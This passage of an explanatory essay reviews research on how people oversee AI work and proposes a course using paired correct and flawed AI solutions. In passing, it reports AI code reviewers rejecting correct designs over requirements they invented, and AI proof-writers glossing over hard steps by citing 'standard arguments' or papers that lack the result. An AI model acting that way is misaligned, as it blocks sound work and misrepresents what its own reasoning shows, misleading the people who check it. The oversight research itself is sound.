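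Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the assistant's. Suppose a person knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions, and the assistant is right 70% of the time, both on those questions and on the rest. The person gets all 50 familiar questions right and 35 of the others, so they score 85 to the assistant's 70 without finding any flaws in its reasoning. If the questions were so hard that the person knew none of the answers, they would accept all the assistant's errors and score 70 too.

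The number of turns is indirect evidence, since people probably also talked longer about harder questions. But the pattern also appeared in a repeat of the trial with a stronger model. It did not appear in the trial's other task, where participants answered questions about a story too long to read in the time they had, and so could rarely have known the answers beforehand.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 before answering difficult questions, each with two possible answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people who used it were right 69% of the time. Participants who also read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

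The main experiment gave people more time and let them consult other sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated how likely each of the two answers was. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised their estimate again. Half the participants also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

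This adds up to about 16 hours of research per person. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who accepted all its answers would have scored 75%. Participants with the guiding questions scored 73% and those without them scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. Each question had only two options, so choosing the one GPT-4 hadn't chosen meant rejecting its answer. The scores therefore measure how well participants judged whether GPT-4 was right, but not whether they could locate or explain an error.

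Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, but many took finding no evidence against an answer as support for it. One participant, whose confidence in a wrong answer had grown, wrote: "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

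That explanation is plausible but not certain. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, so we can't tell what the same people would have concluded without it. The topics were also hard for outsiders, and the guiding questions were often unhelpful. Specialists reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of it likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Help from a model trained to find errors can be better, as it was for the contractors who reviewed code with CriticGPT.

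The task in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) was easy, so difficulty can't explain the results. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one student's exercise with five answers, a list showing which answers were right, and an existing grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single right answer, which deserved a 2, so the existing grade was either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed that grade to either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own grade.

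| Grade already given | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 points from the fair grade | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair grade. On average, teachers therefore corrected about half of the error when the grade was too harsh and a little less when it was too lenient, whoever they were told had given it. The AI label made a significant difference only when the grade was too harsh. Goulas and colleagues put this difference at 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.2 points, or about 14%. The label's effect was small compared with the effect of seeing an existing grade.

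Goulas and colleagues explain the effect mainly by how able and responsible the teachers thought the AI grader was. This explanation is less convincing, because the teachers rated the grader after choosing their own grade, so their ratings may partly be a way of justifying that choice. Teachers also rated human graders as more able than AI ones in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more competent. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain. The results show no sign that familiarity with technology protects people from deferring to AI.

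Every teacher in this experiment saw a wrong grade, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms, and d′ can't be calculated from its results. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, a trial registered in 2025, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos plan to study whether contextual information and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad, which would fill this gap.

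People sometimes trust AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. When a doctor and an AI system rely on the same scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests. Teaching everyone to be more suspicious of AI might help the Greek teachers with harsh grades but make these radiologists worse.

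### Teaching people when to rely on a model

A more precise course would tell people where a particular model is strong and where it is weak. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) tried to teach this with examples in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*. People read passages and answered questions about them, and could press a button to let an AI system answer instead. The researchers sorted the questions into 11 topics and simulated the system, making it always right on some topics and always wrong on the rest.

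Participants began each lesson by answering a question. After finding out whether they and the AI were right, they saw two more questions: a similar one that led to the same advice, such as not to rely on the AI, and a less similar one that led to the opposite advice. They also saw ten words typical of the topic, such as "genus", "shrubs" and "flowering", and wrote down the lesson in their own words. In this example, a good lesson might be that the AI is bad at questions about plants. The contrasting question helps learners see where the rule stops applying, so they don't conclude that the AI is bad at all of science.

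The experiment had three groups of 50 people. The first took nine of these lessons. The second saw 18 examples picked by a standard method and solved half of them, but had no contrasting questions or topic words. The third had no lessons but was the only group that could see the AI's answer during the test. In the first group, 25 people wrote down the right lessons, compared with 14 in the second.

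This result is encouraging for teaching with pairs, but the two groups also differed in which examples they saw and whether they had the topic words, so we can't attribute it to the contrast alone. The benefit in the test was also limited. Answers earned points out of 100 for the words they shared with the correct answer. The group with contrasting questions averaged 58, the group with examples alone 53 and the untaught group 58. When people taught with contrasting questions answered a question themselves, they scored 68, ten points above the untaught group, so they had become better at recognising when to rely on themselves. When they left the question to the AI, they scored 51, compared with 58 for the untaught group.

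Within the group taught with contrasting questions, people who wrote down the right lessons scored 63, and the rest scored 54. Understanding the lessons may have caused this difference, but more careful participants would probably both write better lessons and score higher. Even people who wrote down the right lessons did not always follow them.

In a later study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a real AI instead of a simulated one. They developed a program that searches for groups of cases in which people rely on a model too much or too little. A language model then describes each group and refines the description by looking at similar cases outside the group. The result is a rule such as "ignore the AI on highways at night". Participants learned each rule by judging an example, finding out whether they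 and the AI were right, and then reading the rule and browsing other cases it covered. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. Some participants also saw a recommendation for each item on whether to use the AI's answer.

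| Who decided | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, which was only just significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The benefit also seems fragile, because the same trained people scored lower when the recommendations appeared on the screen, and their advantage over untrained people was then no longer significant. The lessons made no difference on the exam questions.

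The two tasks differed in how well people could do without the AI. On traffic lights, people and the model were about equally accurate, so people who knew when to ignore the model could reasonably rely on their own judgement. On the exam questions, people were 20 percentage points less accurate than the model. For example, a participant who correctly learns that GPT-3.5 is right on only 60% of the questions in some subject should still accept its answers if they would get 50% right alone. Mozannar and colleagues also suspect that the model's explanations were persuasive.

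Neither study measured whether people could find an error in a piece of work. The 2022 test hid the AI's answer from the people who had taken lessons, so they could only predict from the question whether the AI would be right. The 2023 test scored people's final answers, which depend on their own knowledge as well as their judgement of the model.

### Which failures are worth teaching

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why the lessons about GPT-3.5 had failed. They considered whether the model's errors followed no pattern that people could learn, whether the program had described the patterns badly, and whether final accuracy was the wrong measure of what people had learned.

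To look for patterns, they defined two quantities for any group G of questions:

coverage(G) = wrong answers in G / all wrong answers

error ratio(G) = wrong answers in G / right answers in G

Coverage shows how much of the problem a warning about the group would address. The error ratio shows how often the warning would be justified. Suppose a model answers 1,000 mathematics questions and gets 200 wrong. A teacher could warn students about any of three groups:

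| Group of questions | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several steps | 150 | 450 | 75% | 0.33 |
| Percentages | 50 | 70 | 25% | 0.71 |
| Compound interest in leap years | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4.00 |

The warning about questions with several steps covers most of the errors, but three quarters of the answers it flags are right. The warning about leap years is usually justified but will rarely be useful. The warning about percentages is probably the best one to teach. Stringham and colleagues chose a minimum error ratio of 0.5 for a pattern worth teaching, which means one wrong answer for every two right ones, or an error rate of one in three. They note that medicine might justify a lower minimum. The right minimum depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, as does the best threshold for objecting.

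By this standard, GPT-3.5 had patterns worth teaching. Every mathematics subject in the exam questions passed the minimum, as did two health subjects that accounted for 37% of the model's errors on health questions. On a separate collection of school mathematics problems, five kinds of problem passed for GPT-3.5 and covered 38% of its errors. For the newer GPT-4o, only one kind passed, and it covered 11% of errors, so learning that pattern would leave someone unprepared for the other 89%. These counts leave out one kind of problem with no correct answers.

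The descriptions were weaker. Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could rediscover patterns the researchers already knew, and had a language model rate each match from 1 to 5. The program from the 2023 study never averaged more than 3.25 on any set of errors. Descriptions rated about 3 often left out something important and could mislead a learner. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, averaging up to 4.47.

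To examine the measure of success, they repeated part of the 2023 experiment with a different test. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, read 20 exam questions and recorded whether they would use the AI for each one. The participants then studied the descriptions from 2023 and judged the same questions again. They did not have to answer the questions, so their knowledge of the subjects mattered less.

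This time the lessons seemed to work. Eighteen of the 20 people became better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average gain was large (d = 0.88). But the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions twice. The researchers also recruited people they knew, after a trial run with online workers produced many careless answers.

Predictions improved on average but got much worse in some subjects. They improved in ten of 15 categories (nine exam subjects and one group of questions that fitted none of the descriptions), got worse in four subjects and did not change in one. The share of correct predictions rose from 13% to 87% on general facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Nearly all the subjects where predictions improved were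 named in the descriptions. Where predictions got worse, people seem to have applied descriptions that did not really fit.

These learners knew the rule but not its limits. Contrasting cases, which pair a question that fits a description with a similar one that doesn't, might show learners where the rule stops applying. The 2022 lessons contained such contrasts, but Stringham and colleagues did not test them.

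The skill they measured is close to error anticipation, which Barbieri, Booth and colleagues studied in algebra students. Anticipating errors helps an overseer decide which work to check most carefully, but it can't replace the checking, because an AI still gets many answers right in its weak subjects and some wrong in its strong ones.

Lists of weaknesses also go out of date. The traffic-light model follows a design from 2015, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are several generations behind the models of late 2026. A reviewer who still believed that AI is bad at elementary mathematics would waste time checking sums. In school mathematics, the number of teachable patterns fell from five with GPT-3.5 to one with GPT-4o. If this trend continues, the remaining errors will be harder to describe in a few rules, and overseers will depend more on their ability to examine the work itself.

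### Grading AI solutions in a university course

In spring 2025, an algorithms course at Purdue University gave students practice at grading AI solutions. Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, randomly assigned the study groups of 220 students to one of two versions of the homework. Each assignment had four exercises, and the first three were the same for everyone. For the last and hardest, half the class solved a problem, while the other half gave the problem to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and graded its solution. The two halves switched roles after the midterm exam.

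In one exercise, graders checked ChatGPT's solutions to the problem of building the longest possible roller coaster from a set of spare parts. Each part is a series of one-foot climbs and drops, and the ride must start and end on the ground without ever going below it. A correct method sorts the parts by how far each one dips, then fills in a two-dimensional table with the best ride for each part and height. ChatGPT's solutions did not sort the parts and often used a one-dimensional table. The graders had to decide whether the solution worked and, if not, point to the flaw and explain whether it was minor or serious. They did not have to write a correct solution, and the assignment did not include one.

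Each exam included one question that required the same main idea as an earlier homework problem. The table compares students who had graded an AI solution to the homework problem with students who had solved it.

| Exam result | Had graded AI solutions | Had solved the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm, whole exam (out of 101) | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| Midterm, related question (out of 15) | 1.6 | 2.0 |
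| Final, related question (out of 15) | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Final, all questions on second-half topics | 46.4% | 45.9% |

None of these differences was significant. The 95% interval for the midterm runs from 4.8 points worse for the graders to 2.6 points better (about −0.35 to 0.19 standard deviations). The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because students in the same study group may have had similar results. The related midterm question provides very little evidence, because more than half of the students in each group scored zero on it.

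Even a very effective exercise might not have changed these results much, because students did only three of the special exercises before each exam, each worth 10 of the 100 points in an assignment. Students who spent this time judging someone else's algorithm did not clearly fall behind in designing their own, which is mildly good news for a teacher who wants to add practice in checking. However, Dickey and colleagues point out that the trial was not designed to show that the two activities are equivalent.

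The exams tested problem solving, so the trial does not show whether grading made students better at finding errors, as studying incorrect examples did for Heemsoth and Heinze's students. The homework scores give some indication of this skill, because students earned credit for correctly diagnosing ChatGPT's mistakes. Their average scores on the six exercises ranged from 5.4 to 7.2 out of 10. But the other students didn't grade the same solutions, and the topics changed each time, so the scores can't show whether students improved.

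The choice of problems also limited what the graders could learn. Dickey and colleagues deliberately picked problems that ChatGPT consistently got wrong or left incomplete, so a student who noticed this could start each exercise by assuming there was a flaw. The exercises still give useful practice in locating and explaining errors, but little in recognising sound work, and they might even encourage false alarms.

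Dickey and colleagues suggest asking future students to find the first invalid step, construct a case where the algorithm fails, and fix the algorithm. Vague objections would be less likely to suffice for these tasks. Showing students a correct solution after their own attempt would add a comparison and leave the explanation until last, as Schwartz and Bransford recommend.

### Explaining where the AI and a person would differ

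The Purdue graders had to work out for themselves how ChatGPT's reasoning differed from correct reasoning. Another approach is to point out the difference while people are using AI advice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues assigned each of 628 people to one of five versions of a task in which they chose the best exercise for fictional characters.

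One character, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor group activities. Many people would recommend resistance training, but the AI recommends pilates. In an ordinary explanation, the AI lists everything in favour of pilates: the intensity suits Natalie, it builds muscle and flexibility, and people usually do it indoors in groups. In a contrastive explanation, the AI says that many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for building muscle, but that pilates does much more for flexibility. It leaves out the points on which the two exercises don't differ.

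To produce such an explanation, one model chooses the best exercise, and a second model, trained on earlier participants' choices, predicts what a typical person would choose. The program then identifies the considerations that distinguish the two choices, and a language model puts them into words. The predicted choice is meant to represent a likely misconception, as the flawed solution does in a well-chosen pair.

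People who received contrastive explanations improved their own decision-making significantly more than people who received ordinary ones, and their decisions were no less accurate while they had the AI's help. Buçinca and colleagues also tested a version that compared the AI's answer with a randomly chosen one. People learned more when the comparison was with the predicted human choice, but this difference was only marginally significant. The evidence that contrastive explanations help is therefore stronger than the evidence that the contrast has to match a common mistake. In another version, participants chose first, and the explanation compared the AI's answer with their choice. They learned about as much as people who saw the predicted choice, but felt less competent and less in control.

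Participants got better at choosing an exercise without help, which is a form of problem solving. Knowing why pilates suits Natalie better should make it easier to notice when an AI system wrongly recommends something else, but that would need its own test. The study also covered only short-term learning, so the benefit may fade, as it seems to in other research on comparison.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing pairs with single examples. One group saw two answers and the reasons for preferring one, while another saw a single answer and its justification. However, the explanations also differed in length and focus. The 2022 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues made a similar comparison for learning when to rely on an AI system, with the complications described above. None of these experiments trained one group on contrasting pairs of AI solutions and another on single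 solutions, then tested how well both groups found errors in new AI work.

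## How to build a course for overseers from paired examples

No one has tested a complete course that trains people to check AI work by comparing solutions. Researchers have tested many possible parts of such a course, mostly by measuring how well people solve problems. The design below combines the parts that have some support. A few steps have reasonable evidence, others have only a plausible argument, and the combination needs its own trial.

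### Pairs from FindTheFlaws

A trainer needs solutions whose errors someone has already found. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) offers five datasets of long solutions for research on oversight, most of them annotated by people with relevant expertise. The researchers tested how well eight AI models could judge whether a solution was flawed and explain the flaw. The table shows the best score by any model in each of the three subjects in one dataset.

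| Subject | Size | Where the flaws come from | Judging (F1) | Explaining the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 222 solutions | GPT-4's own mistakes | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science | 382 solutions | GPT-4 drafted them and experts revised most | 0.80 | 69% |
| Applying theorems | 190 solutions | GPT-4 planted them and the researchers checked them | 0.87 | 87% |
| Python programs | 633 programs | GPT-4 planted them and tests confirmed them | 0.98 | – |
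| Surgery | 212 arguments | Mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in defending an assigned answer | 0.94 | 82% |
| Lojban | 120 arguments | As for surgery | 0.90 | 87% |
| US law | 40 arguments | As for surgery | 0.90 | 82% |

F1 is high here when a model accepts most of the correct solutions and few of the flawed ones. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. GPT-4o judged the science solutions about as well as two other models but explained the flaws less well, which is a reason to ask learners to explain their verdicts.

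The science questions are probably the most useful for a course. GPT-4 drafted a correct solution and a deceptive one for each question, both in numbered steps, and 20 experts, 17 of them with doctorates, checked and revised the drafts (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, longer version). The experts tried to give each deceptive solution one clear first error and to choose errors that would fool a non-expert who could search the internet.

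The effort to make the first error clear only partly succeeded. When given the correct and flawed solutions together, the model o3 identified the same first error as the experts in 79% of cases. The best model without the correct solution did so in 69%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A reader with both versions may therefore reasonably point to a different step about a fifth of the time, so a course should not mark learners on the step number alone.

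Only part of the collection comes as pairs. A trainer can use 191 science questions and 95 theorem questions directly, because each has a correct and a flawed solution. The programs are not paired, because each was written for a different problem. But GPT-4 wrote the buggy ones for problems in a public archive that also holds correct human solutions, so a trainer could look those up to complete the pairs.

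An argument with the right conclusion can still be flawed, so it may not be suitable as the correct example in a pair. Annotators found problems in 323 of 648 arguments that reached the right conclusion about whether a program worked. In a test on arguments of this kind, the best model identified the problem 40% of the time and human annotators 26%. A few of these flawed arguments belong in a course, because an overseer who checks only the conclusion will miss the flaws.

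### Mistakes that AI systems make by themselves

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planting flaws is partly artificial. This matters for training because people can find invented mistakes and still miss real ones, as the physics students did. Planted errors are good for introducing a principle because the trainer can choose exactly what they illustrate. Mistakes that AI systems made while trying to be right are better for later practice and for tests. There is fairly strong evidence that planted errors tend to be easier to find, but no one has compared the two kinds in training overseers.

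Course designers can now take some real mistakes from research mathematics. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Two or three expert referees read each of the 39 AI solutions, and the organisers released the solutions, the human proofs and the referees' reports. The referees often found that the AI systems had worked through routine parts in detail and glossed over the hardest step. In some solutions, the systems asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments" or cited papers that did not contain the result. A course could therefore teach overseers to find the hardest step and check it first.

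Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues turned some of this material into 16 labelled proofs, 13 flawed and 3 sound (*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, 2026). For each of the 24 errors, they give the passage where it occurs and describe what is wrong. They kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, which makes the labels more reliable but may leave out the subtlest cases.

They also show how small a real error can look. In an AI-written solution to a competition problem, an earlier result shows that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly takes this to mean that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set containing 1 and −2 satisfies the earlier result but not the later claim. A reader who remembers the result only roughly would probably miss the error.

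For programs, trainers can use the 97 of Mahmud's pairs of circuit designs that contain a real AI failure. Trainers who need more can imitate *BugPilot* (2025), in which AI agents added features to existing software and sometimes broke it by accident. These accidental bugs were more varied than bugs made on request. Training on them also made AI programmers about 2% better with half as many examples, though that result concerns fixing software, not reviewing it.

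### Finding a correct version to trust

The work that most needs oversight may be beyond the trainer's ability. The trainer can still build a pair if an outside check shows which version is right.

Running tests on a program is the easiest check, but it can mislead. Mahmud examined designs that had failed their tests and found six that worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Before Mahmud removed them, these six accounted for half of the bugs that AI reviewers had apparently missed. A course item like this would teach learners to distrust a correct judgement. Passing every test doesn't prove that a program is right either, since the tests may not include the case in which it fails.

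In mathematics, a trainer can look for a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as one checked exhaustively, usually by computer, at the level of the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a widely used program for checking proofs this way. *LeanTutor* (2026) provides 371 small proofs suited to beginners, written in plain language with matching Lean versions, and 146 of them contain deliberate logical errors.

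With research-level work, the trainer also has to check that Lean proved the right statement. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). In around 38 of 290 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did (same post, quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). Translating a theorem into Lean is also difficult for people. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), AI audits found mistakes in 11 of 50 statements that mathematicians had translated by hand and reviewed.

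A correct Lean proof of the right theorem may not support the written proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on fluid flow does not correspond to the plain-language proof. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a trainer who wants a sound written proof as a reference would have to compare the two.

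Another option is to wait until someone resolves the problem. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its papers over a sign error, attached notices explaining the gap, and repaired proofs in some of the fourteen papers it revised. The old and new versions of a repaired paper form a pair, although the new version may also contain errors that its authors haven't noticed. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers whose authors had later disclosed 109 errors. Some of these papers have no correct partner. In one case, the author admits in a note that a lemma's proof fails and that nobody knows whether the main result is true.

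An AI system can sometimes write the corrected version. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts confirmed 26 errors in AI proofs. The AI then read a summary of each error and proved the result again, and all 26 new proofs avoided the original errors. Because both versions have the same author, learners can't use a change of style to guess which is flawed. But a person, not just an AI judge, should confirm the corrections. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), AI graders gave credit to two olympiad proofs that received only one point each from the official graders.

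Human labels contain errors too. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) has 5,062 AI proofs of 1,010 problems and estimates from double-graded proofs that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time. If two judges erred independently, their shared label would be wrong in only about 0.3% of the cases where they agreed. This is a best case, because a convincing mistake may fool both. The corpus often has several proofs of the same problem, so it is a good source of pairs in which both proofs are correct.

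### The order of a lesson

In each lesson, learners would judge one solution on its own, compare it with its paired solution, and find the first point where the two conflict. They would then explain why the conflict matters, read the general principle, and judge new solutions that are shown without a pair. The table rates the evidence for each choice.

| Choice | Support | Main evidence | Did it measure error detection? |
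|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone first | Moderate | Students learned more from an explanation after studying the data themselves | No |
| Compare with a partner | Mixed | Comparing cases usually helps, but the largest trial of correct and incorrect pairs found no overall benefit | No |
| Find the first conflict | Weak | Theory suggests that people must match two cases before their differences make sense | No |
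| Explain why it matters | Moderate | Erroneous examples taught more when learners wrote or received explanations | Mostly no |
| Read the principle last | Promising but narrow | Three experiments with 75 students | No |
| Judge new items with feedback | Moderate | People became better at spotting AI-generated faces | Yes, but only in images |
| Include pairs of correct solutions | Moderate | Comparing methods made algebra students more flexible, and normal X-rays sometimes helped diagnosis | Partly |
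| Remove the partner gradually | Weak | Teachers do this with worked examples, but no one has tried it with overseers | No |

Overseers first judge each example without seeing its partner, partly because the partner can make the task too easy, as it may have done in the experiment on faulty reasoning. If their verdict turns out to be wrong, they also have a specific mistake to explain. The trainer, meanwhile, gets a record of what they can do without help.

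Learners should say what the two solutions have in common before they look for the first conflict between them. Two solutions conflict where their claims cannot both be true, or where only one of them does what the task requires. Different steps can both be valid, as when one solution multiplies out a bracket and the other divides first.

Pairs of correct solutions give learners practice at telling a harmless difference between solutions from a conflict with the specification. The AI reviewers in Mahmud's study needed this practice, since they rejected correct designs far more often than they missed bugs. Their objections were often based on invented requirements, such as a coding convention that the specification never mentioned. People may make the same mistake with unfamiliar methods. About a third of the pairs could contain two correct solutions, though that proportion is a guess. Learners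 should not know in advance which pairs these are.

The trainer should then remove the partner example in stages, because overseers won't have one when they review real work. Early lessons could show the whole partner, later ones only its result or a single key step, and the last ones only feedback after the learner's verdict. A trainer could group examples by type of error at first and mix the types once learners recognise them, though the medical experiments on mixing had conflicting results.

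### A worked lesson

Suppose a shop asks two AI systems to each write a program that calculates what share of its customers have complained. The shop has one table of customers and another in which each row records a complaint and its date. Both programs run without an error message.

Version A:

```
customers["complained"] = customers["id"].isin(complaints["id"])
share = customers["complained"].mean()
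```

Version B:

```
table = customers.merge(complaints, on="id", how="left")
table["complained"] = table["date"].notna()
share = table["complained"].mean()
```

Version A marks each customer who appears in the list of complaints, then calculates the share who are marked. Version B joins the two tables, marks the rows that have a complaint date, and calculates the share of marked rows. Both plans are reasonable. The trainer gives learners a small example with four customers, Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee. Ana has complained twice and Dee once.

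Two of the four customers have complained, so version A correctly reports 50%. But joining the tables gives Ana two rows, one for each complaint, so version B counts three marked rows out of five and reports 60%. This is a functional bug, meaning that the program runs but does the wrong thing. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that functional bugs were the most common kind.

Learners see version B alone for the first prompt and both versions after that. Nobody tells them which version is right until they have answered.

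| Prompt | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would you accept this program? How sure are you? If you object, where does it first go wrong? | "Yes. It runs, and it keeps the customers who never complained." | "No. I count two customers out of four, but the program gives 60%. I suspect the merge." |
| What do both versions do? | "A is shorter and doesn't merge anything." | "Both mark who complained and then take an average. A averages over four customers and B over five rows." |
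| Where do they first conflict? | "On the last line, because the answers are different." | "After the merge, Ana has two rows in B. She has only one in A." |
| Why does it matter, and when would nobody notice? | "It makes the share wrong." | "B counts Ana once for each complaint. If nobody complained twice, B would be right, so a test without repeat complaints would miss the bug." |

Some of the weak answers are defensible. The error arguably occurs in the last line of version B, since joining the tables does no harm if the program later counts each customer once. A marker should accept either location from a learner who explains that the program counts Ana twice. The weak answer fails because the learner has noticed only that the results differ, which would be impossible with version B alone.

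The trainer then shows how large the error can become. If 100 of 1,000 customers complain three times each, the true share of customers who complained is 10%. Version B has 900 rows for the customers who didn't complain and 300 for those who did, so it gives 300 out of 1,200, or 25%. Learners read the principle only after seeing this example: before calculating a share or an average, check what each row stands for.

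The next pair shows version A again, beside a version C that removes repeat complaints before joining the tables. Both give 50%. A learner who has concluded that joining tables is a mistake will reject version C and find out why that is wrong.

Learners then judge single programs, some sound and some flawed, and get feedback after each. One flawed program joins a hospital's list of patients to their prescriptions before averaging the patients' ages, so people with more prescriptions count more. Programs like this test near transfer. To test far transfer, learners could check a report that involves no code. For example, a school with one class of 10 students and one of 90 asks every student how large their class is and reports an average class size of 82. The average size of the two classes is 50. The report averages over students when it should average over classes, and a learner who knows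 only about merged tables may miss the error.

### Testing whether pairs improve detection

A trial could isolate the effect of seeing solutions together. Researchers would randomly assign people to two groups that received the same solutions, prompts, explanations, feedback and time. One group would see both solutions on the screen at once, while the other would see them one after the other. If the budget allowed, a third group could spend the same amount of time judging single solutions with feedback, to test whether the full course is better than simple practice.

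Every learner would take a test before the course and another at least a month after it, judging each solution on its own. The later test would include new types of error, real AI mistakes and sound solutions that use unusual methods. The main outcome would be d′ (sensitivity) on the delayed test, reported separately for familiar and new types of error, along with c (response bias). People who didn't know which group each learner was in would mark the explanations.

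Both groups need the same information about how often the AI is wrong. Partway through the annotation for FindTheFlaws, Recchia and colleagues warned the clinicians that the model got only about 20% of the questions right. One clinician's agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, while their agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians, who shared the second set of reviews, hardly changed. A warning can evidently affect some checkers without training.

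The number of people needed in each group depends on the effect size, d, that the researchers want to be able to detect:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

1.96 corresponds to a 5% two-sided threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (80% power). Halving the effect size quadruples the required group size.

| Effect size | Where the figure comes from | People per group |
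|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | Seeing cases together instead of one after another | About 115 |
| 0.22 | Comparison, when the test came on a later day | About 324 |
| 0.136 | Erroneous examples against correct examples or problem solving | About 848 |

None of these figures is an effect on d′, so they are only rough guides. Because the test is delayed, 324 people per group is a more sensible target than 115. A trial with 115 per group would have less than a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.22. Some people will miss the delayed test, as more than a third of students did in one of the ECG experiments. If a third drop out, the researchers would have to recruit 486 per group to end with 324. If scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first test would reduce the number who need to take the delayed test to about 207 per group.

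A realistic error rate also makes it hard to measure an individual learner's skill. Suppose a learner would catch 70% of flawed solutions and object to 20% of sound ones in the long run, which is a d′ of about 1.4. With 20 flawed and 20 sound solutions, the standard error of the learner's measured d′ is about 0.4 by the usual approximation. If only 5% of the 40 solutions are flawed, the learner sees two flawed solutions and the standard error is nearly 1, which makes the individual score almost useless.

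Researchers could use an evenly mixed set of correct and flawed solutions to measure each learner's d′, and a longer set with few errors to see how each group behaves when errors are rare. For the second set, they would pool each group's judgements instead of calculating a d′ for each person.

Time limits what such a trial can cover. The clinicians in FindTheFlaws spent a median of 29 minutes on a question, so a test with 40 such questions would take more than 19 hours. Forty short programs at five minutes each would take a little over three hours. A first trial would therefore have to use short items, and a good result would not show that the course helps people check a long proof.

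### Keeping the examples current

The errors in a course will become outdated as models improve. *RefGrader* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made fewer naive errors in olympiad proofs, such as trying to prove a general claim from a few examples, than earlier work had reported. Many of the flaws in FindTheFlaws come from GPT-4, a much older model. Trainers could keep the order of the lessons but replace the examples regularly, and draw part of each test from the newest models' mistakes.

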